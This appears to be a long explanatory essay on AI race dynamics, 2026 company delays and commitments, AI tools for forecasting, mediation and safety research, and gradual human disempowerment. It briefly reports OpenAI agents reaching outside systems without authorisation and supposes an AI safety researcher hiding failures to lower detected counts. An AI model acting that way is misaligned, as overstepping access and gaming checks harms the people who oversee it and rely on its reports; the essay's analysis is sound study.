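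Extra teams generally increase the danger, but they can reduce it if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. This is because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to come first when it has more rivals. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five.

The percentages are not forecasts, because in the model there is only one race, the winner takes everything, and nobody can make an agreement or pass a law. Real companies release several AI systems a year, and everybody can learn from a small accident with one before the next. But the model does give a reason to watch whether companies become less careful when their leads shrink.

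Armstrong and colleagues' result is about knowing how close a rival is to winning, and it is easy to misapply to other kinds of knowledge. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies fail to coordinate partly because they know too little about what a rival would do if it saw danger. He cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing to a shared goal when they were unsure where the danger began, even though they wanted the goal and understood the stakes. He also thinks that people who can't tell how others will respond expect less cooperation, and so offer less. A company could publish how it would respond to danger without revealing much about how close it is to winning.

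### What companies and governments did in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it dropped the promise, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, and replaced it with regular risk reports and a roadmap of goals that it calls non-binding. One goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company plans at least to match its competitors' safety measures, but won't delay development if it can't match them despite considerable effort.

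Mengesha points to a related provision that lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without them. He calls this a relaxation of Anthropic's commitments. We would also expect it from the racing model, since a team that can't rely on its rivals' caution has less reason to be cautious itself.

In August Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal model, "Model 2", stronger than the ones it sold, and no plans to release it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A company can still use an unreleased model in its own research, so withholding a product doesn't necessarily slow development. One analyst told Axios that if Anthropic didn't pause internally while others slowed down, it would probably be first to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as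 people.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer. In September, it delayed training its most powerful models, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Both decisions came after its agents had reached outside systems without authorisation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. He argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could now greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what its rivals did, but Amodei said the rest of his plan required coordination.

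The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

Anthropic has since given evaluators access. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies aren't giving evaluators the full access an employee has, because they have intellectual property to protect. Arms inspectors face the same difficulty when a base holds secrets unrelated to the banned weapon.

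After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. The channel may help each government tell an accident from an attack, but it doesn't limit what AI either country trains.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. Two months later, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and called for a law.

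In the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

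Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors. Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that, apart from the evaluators, the company doesn't intend to limit its pace unilaterally. It also expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI.

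On 30 November Amodei publicly announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now giving its length as "at least six weeks", from November to January. He said no incident had prompted it, and gave better alignment as a reason alongside the security of the weights. Anthropic also said it would move more than 100 technical staff to safety work, and would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on more capable ones. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the start date was still January on 3 December, and customers could use the existing models as before. The delay could grow longer. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents all these steps as experiments. They don't restore the promise that Anthropic dropped in February.

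Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* later the same day. They said the September pause brought a real competitive disadvantage, and argued that a company that slows down alone can't know whether the others are doing the same. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they want developers to agree on limits but don't say who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking them.

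### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If he is right, a lead of a few months or a delay of six weeks matters more than it used to.

Most of the direct evidence comes from the companies themselves. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. Critical pieces such as *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* repeat this figure. Anthropic also says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised that work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

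AI can do a large share of the work in a research project without making the project much faster. If writing code takes 30% of the time, and AI does four-fifths of it instantly, the project still takes 76% as long as before. The coding is five times faster, but the project is only about a third faster, because people still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results.

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In January 2026, it found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. But METR's tasks are now too short to measure the best models reliably, and it considers any result above 16 hours unreliable.

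The research institute Epoch AI combines many AI tests into a single index. It found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, but this near-doubling of pace hasn't happened again. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch puts the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, when a second doubling would need roughly 28. The score of OpenAI's flagship model rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

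So the index shows no sign of a further, sustained doubling. This doesn't refute Amodei, because a few months are too short to establish a trend and the index omits models that companies keep to themselves. Progress also depends on computing power and money, so AI's contribution could be growing even if the overall rate of progress is steady. Anthropic can't measure the change much better. According to Axios, it said in August that it was less confident in its risk assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

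This uncertainty also affects the race, because a company that can't tell how fast it is moving will find it hard to know how much time a delay has gained. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

### Sacrifice or publicity

Amodei sees the delays as part of what he calls a race to the top. When Anthropic adopts a safety practice, he says, job candidates choose the company because of it, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In terms of the racing model, precautions then help a team hire as well as slow it down. OpenAI's quick promise to match the commitment on evaluators is some evidence for this. So is the fact that Anthropic is not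 only delaying but also taking researchers away from making its models more capable, as Roger Dearnaley points out in a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy its speed as well as its safety practices. Amodei concedes that a company can better influence others to improve when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz also suspects that some candidates mention a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

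*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, goes further and treats the delay as publicity. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its precautions are good enough. It released new models on 22 September and again on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. On the morning that the delay made headlines, the shares rose by about 7%. (The post allows that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may not explain the rise. It also accepts that something really was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.)

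The complaint that nobody can check the delay is strong. The products are weaker evidence, because the models Anthropic sold in the autumn came from training it had already done. If the delay costs the company sales, it will probably do so in 2027. Anthropic may also have made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year by keeping its Mythos model from general release from February to June. Amodei says the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing this, though this is also the company's own account.

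Critics also look at how Anthropic's promises have changed. In October 2024 the company replaced some numerical limits in its safety policy with looser descriptions, and SaferAI cut its score for the company's risk management from 2.2 to 1.9, and a year later to 1.7. Anthropic then removed the pause commitment in the same month that it raised $30 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* stresses that every step came at a higher valuation. That would be true of almost anything Anthropic did in those years, since its valuation kept rising, but the direction of the changes is harder to explain away, because each one left the company freer to continue developing AI.

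Money also helps explain the delay. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand and could wait six weeks without worrying about its bills, unlike a start-up with half a year's cash. But Anthropic still risked falling behind, and he thinks it had already struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. A selfish company might also have wanted this particular delay, because it would lose its lead if thieves copied its weights.

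Restraint can be valuable even when the reasons for it are selfish. DuPont supported limits on CFCs partly because it expected to sell the replacements, and the limits held. With AI, a selfish reason for restraint could disappear as soon as a rival released a much better system.

The year's events fit the racing model only loosely. The February decision fits well, because Anthropic gave up a promise that would have bound it whatever its rivals did. But in November it slowed down alone, weeks after telling investors that it wouldn't slow down without others. Even the most reckless teams in the table take some precautions, so a short delay by one company doesn't contradict the model. If Anthropic's lead over the next American company is three months, a six-week delay is about half of it, which is a real risk but far less than the critics would like.

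### Rivals who don't wait

Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If Chinese developers continued at the same speed, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and six such delays would use up a lead of about eight months.

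In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) accepts that the United States has a short lead but concludes that it needs an agreement with China. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, which is more time than the lead provides. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

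The main disagreement is therefore about how long it will take to make AI safe. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, American companies might gain much of that time by slowing down together. But if it takes ten years, they can't gain enough time this way, however well they cooperate.

Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is more secure than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether Chinese developers could advance the frontier by themselves. Following is easier than leading, so if American developers stopped, a Chinese company six months behind might not overtake them six months later. Neither Mowshowitz nor Amodei has much evidence on this point, because American developers have never stopped.

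The racing model gives a rough idea of what cooperation among American teams could achieve if China didn't join. Suppose there are five hostile teams, four of them American, and nobody knows anyone's skill. If the four merge, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 50%. It would fall to zero only if the two remaining teams also became less hostile, with e at 0.5 instead of 1. The remaining risk comes from each team's fear of its rival, and a similar fear was enough to make peaceful countries arm in the security dilemma.

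### When restraint looks like a cartel

Companies that want to slow down together may also run into antitrust law. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between competitors to hold back their best products could look like one.

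A good motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. A society of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. There are good reasons to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the large American carmakers settled a lawsuit in which the government accused them of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. An agreement to slow down AI could protect the public, or it could protect the leading companies from competition.

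The law explains only part of the companies' behaviour. A company can legally delay its own model, as Anthropic did, or publish what it would do in an emergency, and Congress can require every company to wait. Mengesha's explanation accounts for more of their behaviour. Everyone benefits from caution, but the company that slows down is put at a disadvantage, and vague policies leave managers free to change their minds.

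### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The January start date is an early test of the publicity explanation. If Anthropic had written down its security and alignment standards beforehand, evaluators inside the company could confirm whether it met them before pretraining began. Delaying further because the work wasn't finished would be evidence against that explanation, particularly if a rival had just released a better model. Starting on time with the work incomplete would support Anthropic's critics.

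If OpenAI, Google and xAI delay their own training without being forced to by a law or an accident, there will be some support for Amodei's idea of a race to the top, in which restraint spreads between companies. If they use the time to overtake Anthropic, a company that slows down alone does lose ground. The effect of one delay will be hard to detect from outside, because progress of 14 points a year on Epoch's index amounts to only about 1.6 points in six weeks. Researchers would need to compare the gaps between companies over several delays. A delay by a company that is short of money would be especially informative, because it would show that restraint isn't limited to rich companies.

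The same comparison would work for China. If Chinese models gain on American ones every time American companies slow down, and then pass them, the case against acting alone gets stronger. If they gain but don't pass, Mowshowitz is probably right that following is easier than leading. If a Chinese company delayed a model after an American company did, that would be better evidence for Lifland's approach than another announcement of talks.

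The legal explanation may be the easiest to test, because American companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a proposed agreement. If the department said it wouldn't challenge a joint delay and the companies still didn't sign, something other than competition law would be stopping them.

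## AI used for forecasting, negotiation and safety research

AI companies and governments would find it easier to slow down together if they could foresee dangers, agree on terms quickly and check each other's compliance without exposing secrets. More capable AI makes steering more urgent, but it could also make it easier by helping with all three.

### How AI could help people steer

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, argue that competition has shaped most of history and that advanced AI could either weaken or strengthen its influence. One hopeful possibility is that AI could improve foresight. Researchers have already used machine learning to predict the spread of Zika and COVID-19. In their essay on the Strange Cities blog, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas add that AI could help people find plans that serve long-term goals.

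AI could speed up negotiation too. People are fairly good at finding deals that suit everyone when they talk, but talking takes time. AI assistants could work out thousands of deals in parallel and bring back drafts for approval. They could also protect secrets. Suppose one AI company would delay its next model by up to eight weeks if its rival did the same, and the rival would accept up to five. Neither wants to name its limit, because that might reveal how far ahead it is. The companies could each brief an AI agent, let the two agents settle on five weeks, and then delete both agents.

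In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, inspections fail when they reveal too much beyond whether a country is cheating. An AI inspector could avoid this problem by looking everywhere, reporting only whether it had found a banned weapon, and then being erased.

AI might also help people keep their promises. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest it could help write assurance contracts for nuclear disarmament, which bind each party only if enough others sign. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas imagine parties jointly giving an AI system the power to carry out their agreement. The two countries that couldn't rely on a 60/40 split could put such a system in charge of the disputed resources, though it would need to withstand whichever country grew stronger.

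All of these uses require rivals to trust the same AI. A commenter on the uplift essay discussed below points out that it may be hard to build an AI that rivals can tell isn't secretly helping its developers. A Chinese general, for example, would have good reason to worry about using an AI inspector built in California.

### How AI could make steering harder

Clarke and Whittlestone list about as many dangers as benefits. AI could help a country find and destroy another's previously safe nuclear launchers, weakening its deterrent. Automated warning systems could raise false alarms, and faster decisions would leave officers less time to catch them than Petrov had in 1983. AI could also make it harder to tell who launched an attack. Persuasive AI could split the public into groups that no longer listen to each other, or make everyone distrust every source.

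Competition might also become harsher. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas note that a company can now follow its owners' values and still survive partly because its rivals can't easily expand to replace it, and because people with consciences run those rivals too. Companies run by AI might expand easily and lack a conscience. Automated research could change the world faster than the new tools help people understand it.

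Even an accurate forecast can do harm if rivals use it against each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race to build AI, teams take more risks when they know how skilled every team is. AI that precisely estimated each company's progress would give its rivals that knowledge.

### The case for societal uplift

*‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people destroy it, it will be because of poor collective reasoning, coordination or control of institutions. It claims that a society good enough at all three could largely eliminate man-made existential risk, perhaps forever. Since AI could greatly improve these abilities, the author suggests that using AI this way might deserve even higher priority than technical alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

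The first step is weaker than it looks. If one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction, as in Bostrom's example, "almost nobody" is still about 8,000 people worldwide. A well-coordinated society would have to stop them. According to the essay, governments may need more power to do this, along with much stronger democratic oversight. People also disagree about values, not just facts. For example, someone with a dying parent may knowingly prefer a risky rush towards new medicines.

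One commenter doubts that any level of collective reasoning would be enough forever, because new problems keep arriving. The author largely agrees, and settles for reaching a tipping point after which society can keep solving problems as they come. This goal is more believable, but achieving it would no longer guarantee permanent safety. Another commenter asks why the result wouldn't be a few factions, each peaceful and clear-headed internally, but all wrong about something important and in conflict with one another.

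### AI against human forecasters

Forecasting is the easiest of these abilities to test. The forecasting website Metaculus has run tournaments in which a team of the best AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions about the next few months. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions doesn't affect the selection. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome was about 82% of the probability the humans gave it, for example 41% instead of 50%.

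| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

Metaculus reports that in the spring 2025 contest, which had 93 shared questions, every human also beat every bot. A year later, on 99 questions, the difference between the teams was too small to distinguish from chance, which Metaculus warns isn't the same as a tie. The humans did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often had larger margins when they won. Nine of the ten humans still beat every bot.

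The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which has hundreds of entrants but doesn't necessarily attract the best human forecasters. The winning bot's creator spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

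Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result from ForecastBench. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the forecasters worked mostly alone, although teams do better. The institute says that its comparison gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus's earlier contests, which the humans won easily, but most of that gap had closed by spring 2026.

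AI forecasters may be copying prediction markets. On ForecastBench, one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The copier line* that no entrant, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten those prices by August. This is as much a reason to doubt the human lead as the AI's.

### What a decision-maker needs to know

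Nearly all these questions are about what will happen within a few months. To steer, people need to know what would happen if they acted differently, often decades later. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why this is harder. About a year before it was published, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), and even a good answer to such a question can mislead.

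Suppose AI accidents are rising in half of all futures, and governments pass a safety law in 80% of those futures but only 20% of the rest. The law cuts the chance of a serious accident from 40% to 30% when accidents are rising, and from 10% to 5% when they aren't. A perfect forecaster would report a 25% chance of a serious accident if the law passes and 16% if it doesn't. The law reduces the danger in both cases, but it looks harmful because governments mostly pass it when accidents are rising.

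AI might be able to forecast many more combinations of circumstances than a person could. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which no human team would work through. Researchers can't rerun history to check the answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI on a strategy game called Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game and change one thing.

AI progress has also been unusually hard to predict. According to the essay, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. These underestimates may all come from a single mistake that won't recur, but AI progress is a bad thing to be wrong about if the forecasts are meant to help manage AI.

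### A machine that writes group statements

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses these predictions in a simulated election to choose which statements to show. The members rank the statements they see, criticise the winner and receive revised versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

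The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups became less divided after discussions with the AI mediator, but not after discussions without a mediator, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The results also held in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the UK population.

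The rule for counting the simulated votes can change which statement wins. Suppose five people would rate statement A at 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and statement B at 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5. A has the higher average, but B is better for the least satisfied person. An earlier version of the machine tried both kinds of rule. The 2024 version used rankings instead, partly because people can exaggerate a rating. With rankings, A wins by four votes to one. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, see it as a strength that anyone can inspect and adjust the rule. They also report that the machine gave minority views too much weight after it processed the criticisms.

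Later work has looked for ways to include many more people. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can read thousands of opinions, but each participant still has to read, write and come back as the discussion changes. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This saves time, but groups in the 2024 study came closer together because participants changed their minds, which might not happen when representatives deliberate for them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a more basic objection by Volpe, who thinks aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, because people should be free to reason together without a system pushing them towards agreement.

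### How the same tool can manufacture agreement

Clarke and Whittlestone warn that more capable AI may lead to persuasion tools that tailor their message to each user. Some could do good, like a New York Times chatbot that helped people persuade others to get vaccinated against COVID-19. But self-interested groups could use such tools to gain influence or spread harmful ideas.

A mediator and a persuader both need to predict which words a person will accept. Suppose a city council wants residents to approve a plan, but only 40% would support it if it were given an average wording. Support varies with the wording, with a typical spread of 8 percentage points. If the council has a machine draft 32 versions, all in favour of the plan, and shows residents only the one with the highest predicted support, that version would get about 57% on average. The residents would cast real votes, and the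 council could truthfully say that a majority had agreed.

Less disagreement after a discussion is weak evidence that the discussion was good, because successful propaganda also reduces disagreement. To help with this, the organisers could publish the rejected statements, let participants add their own, and ask participants again a month later, after they had heard from opponents of the plan.

### AI that works on AI safety

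AI could also help with AI safety research. Anthropic says Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development, and AI could do similar work to find and fix dangerous behaviour. Safety measures might then keep up with the technology, which is necessary for faster progress to make the world safer.

An August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers covered ten target failures and compared the systems with 28 human researchers, though its authors warned about that comparison. Such comparisons also require failures that someone already knows how to measure, and the most worrying failures may be those that nobody can measure yet.

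Clarke and Whittlestone describe a police system trained to reduce reported crime. At first it catches criminals, but later it also learns to lower the figure by suppressing complaints. An AI system doing safety research, if rewarded for reducing the number of failures that tests detect, could similarly either fix failures or hide them.

Only a limited number of people can check AI's safety research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI proposes 100 fixes, ten of which merely hide the problem, and human reviewers catch eight of those ten. If AI instead proposes 1,000 fixes, 100 of them bad, and the same reviewers have to hurry and catch only 20, the number of bad fixes that get through rises from two to 80. Safety research would speed up only as much as people's ability to tell good results from bad ones, unless they could trust another AI to do the checking.

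### From better advice to better decisions

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. Price alone shouldn't keep governments from using AI forecasts, and the British government has used one of the start-ups, Mantic. But hedge funds are the quickest buyers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, because they can profit immediately from a good forecast. A founder of another start-up worries that Russia or China may have better systems.

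Governments also have to act on what they learn. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that producing accurate forecasts may now be easier than working out how to use them. The earlier cases support this. Fleming predicted antibiotic resistance in 1945, and most governments waited weeks to act after the first warnings about COVID-19. Better forecasts would have helped only if they had also given doctors and ministers reason to act differently.

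AI mediation has the same limitation. A group may endorse a statement in 15 minutes, but that doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues admire a public consultation that changed how the United States allocates donated kidneys, though it took 20 years. AI could have shortened the discussions, but the new rules saved lives because the people in charge of the transplant system adopted them.

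### Whether the tools will arrive in time

The same advances may produce both useful and dangerous AI tools. AI matched top forecasters in the same year that OpenAI's agents accessed outside systems without authorisation. If the best AI tools for negotiation and inspection also need the most capable models, they may become available only when dangerous AI does.

The uplift essay responds that people could get much more out of the models they already have. Tools that everyone must use, such as aids to public debate, may not need better models. The tools that do need them, such as those for treaties or for overseeing AI companies, need only a few users. Developers can test weaker versions now, so that officials are used to them before a crisis. The essay concedes that this approach fails if AI advances extremely fast.

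The internet's history is a reason for caution about how much AI will help. One commenter says that in 1980 he would have expected the internet to do more for coordination and good decisions than a chatbot would, but it made some things better and others worse. Another recalls that the early internet was surprisingly cooperative until companies learned to maximise the time people spent on it. The author expects current AI to have mixed effects too, but sees some advantages this time, because only a few companies control the most powerful systems and their leaders worry more about causing a catastrophe than the average head of a social media company does.

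Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also favour building these tools early. They think most of the danger will come partway through a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, and they hope that a broad coalition can learn to steer before then, though they doubt it could today. Starting early makes most sense for tools that help even if nobody else adopts them, such as a better outbreak forecast that a health ministry can use on its own. An AI treaty inspector is useless until both governments trust it, and they may need to test it for years on minor agreements before they let it inspect their missiles.

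## Automation and people's influence over their institutions

Better forecasts and faster negotiations help people steer only if governments and companies still have reasons to do what people want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could remove many of those reasons. In their scenario, people keep replacing workers, officials and soldiers with AI because it is cheaper or better. Eventually the institutions that run society no longer depend on people, and act less and less as people want.

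### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but not automatically. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because economies and states need their work and cooperation to run. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has depended on people.

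A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because someone pays her for her work. About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour. If AI did the work, that money would by default go to the AI's owners, and companies would have less reason to make things for people without an income.

States depend on people in similar ways. A government funded by taxes does better if its citizens are healthy and skilled. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a harsh law gently. If AI systems did these jobs and always obeyed, a ruler could govern without most people's consent.

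Competition makes it hard to avoid automating decisions. A company whose managers approve every purchase will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and a country whose officers approve every military move may face the same problem. Those who refuse to automate may lose customers or territory to those who automate, much as foragers lost land to farmers.

Losing economic influence makes political influence harder to defend. People might use their remaining influence to protect what they are losing, for example by voting for limits on automation, but companies that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people permanently losing the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and they count this loss as an existential catastrophe. People might be richer than today for much of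 the time before it happens.

All of this could happen even if no AI sought power and every system did exactly what its owner asked. Technical alignment alone would therefore not solve the problem.

The premise about competition has reasonable historical support. Milner and Solstad find that over the past two hundred years, states adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few of them. The argument depends heavily on a much less certain premise, that institutions would stop serving people they no longer needed.

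### A government funded by four companies

Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, of which £80 billion comes from taxes on wages and £5 billion from four AI companies. Twenty years later it still raises £100 billion a year, but £10 billion comes from taxes on wages and £80 billion from the four companies, which pay £20 billion each.

Electricity is in short supply, and one of the companies threatens to move abroad unless it gets priority. Giving it priority would mean power cuts in people's homes, which would disrupt their work and reduce wage tax revenue by 5%.

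| | When wages fund the state | When AI companies fund the state |
|---|---|---|
| Wage tax lost if homes go without power | £4 billion | £0.5 billion |
| Company tax lost if the company leaves | £1.25 billion | £20 billion |

At first the government loses less money by refusing the company than by giving in. Later, refusing costs it £19.5 billion more, so even ministers who aren't corrupt might give in. Voters can still throw them out, but an opposition party that promises to protect households must explain how it will replace a fifth of the budget, and many of its voters may live on benefits paid from that budget.

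The government could agree with other countries to tax AI companies at the same rate, so that the company would gain less by leaving. The company may also find it hard to move its data centres. But *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on democracy and automation, describes a theory that rich people accept democracy more easily when they can move their wealth out of reach of high taxes. If so, owners who can't leave have more reason to try to control the government.

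### What oil money does to democracy

Governments funded mainly by oil are the closest real example of governments that need little from their citizens, because they can pay for soldiers and services without taxing them much. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income.

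In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that relying on oil makes countries less democratic. They followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found that greater reliance on oil did not generally have this effect. Some oil states may have been dictatorships for other reasons. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already a monarchy when it found oil.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears only from about 1980. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments took over the industry. If this is right, oil money helps rulers resist democracy once they control it, and averaging over two centuries hides the effect.

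This evidence is mostly about how dictatorships survive, and less about how democracies collapse. Norway was a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is. Venezuela's democracy lasted four decades on oil money before it broke down, and scholars still dispute why. A rich democracy with strong institutions may therefore cope with AI revenue much better than the average oil state does with oil revenue. But even oil states need people to staff their armies and ministries, and AI could reduce that need as well.

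### Did conscripts win the vote?

Rulers who needed large armies had a reason to offer ordinary men something in return for fighting. Von Knebel cites research showing that most European universal suffrage laws passed around the time of major wars. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918. Wars also cost money, and people who paid higher taxes could demand a say in how the government spent them.

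Other cases don't fit well with the idea that states extend the vote when they need soldiers. For about seventy years, Prussia conscripted men while giving rich taxpayers' votes much more weight than poor men's. France gave all men the vote in 1848 after a revolution, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without asking them to fight.

Scholars also disagree about how much rulers' fear of their own people contributed to democracy. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote to prevent unrest. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who widened the franchise in 1832, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel doubts that such fear was the main cause, partly because countries where citizens own more guns are not clearly more democratic.

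Employers' need for educated workers may also have helped, by making the wealthy less hostile to public schools. But the benefits of a new school take decades to arrive and are shared by many firms, so a single factory owner had little reason to support one.

People can keep a right after the need that helped create it has gone. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973 and France phased out conscription around 2000, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. This is limited evidence about the effects of advanced AI, because both governments still needed those men as workers and taxpayers, and AI could remove these needs at about the same time.

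### When serving people stops being an advantage

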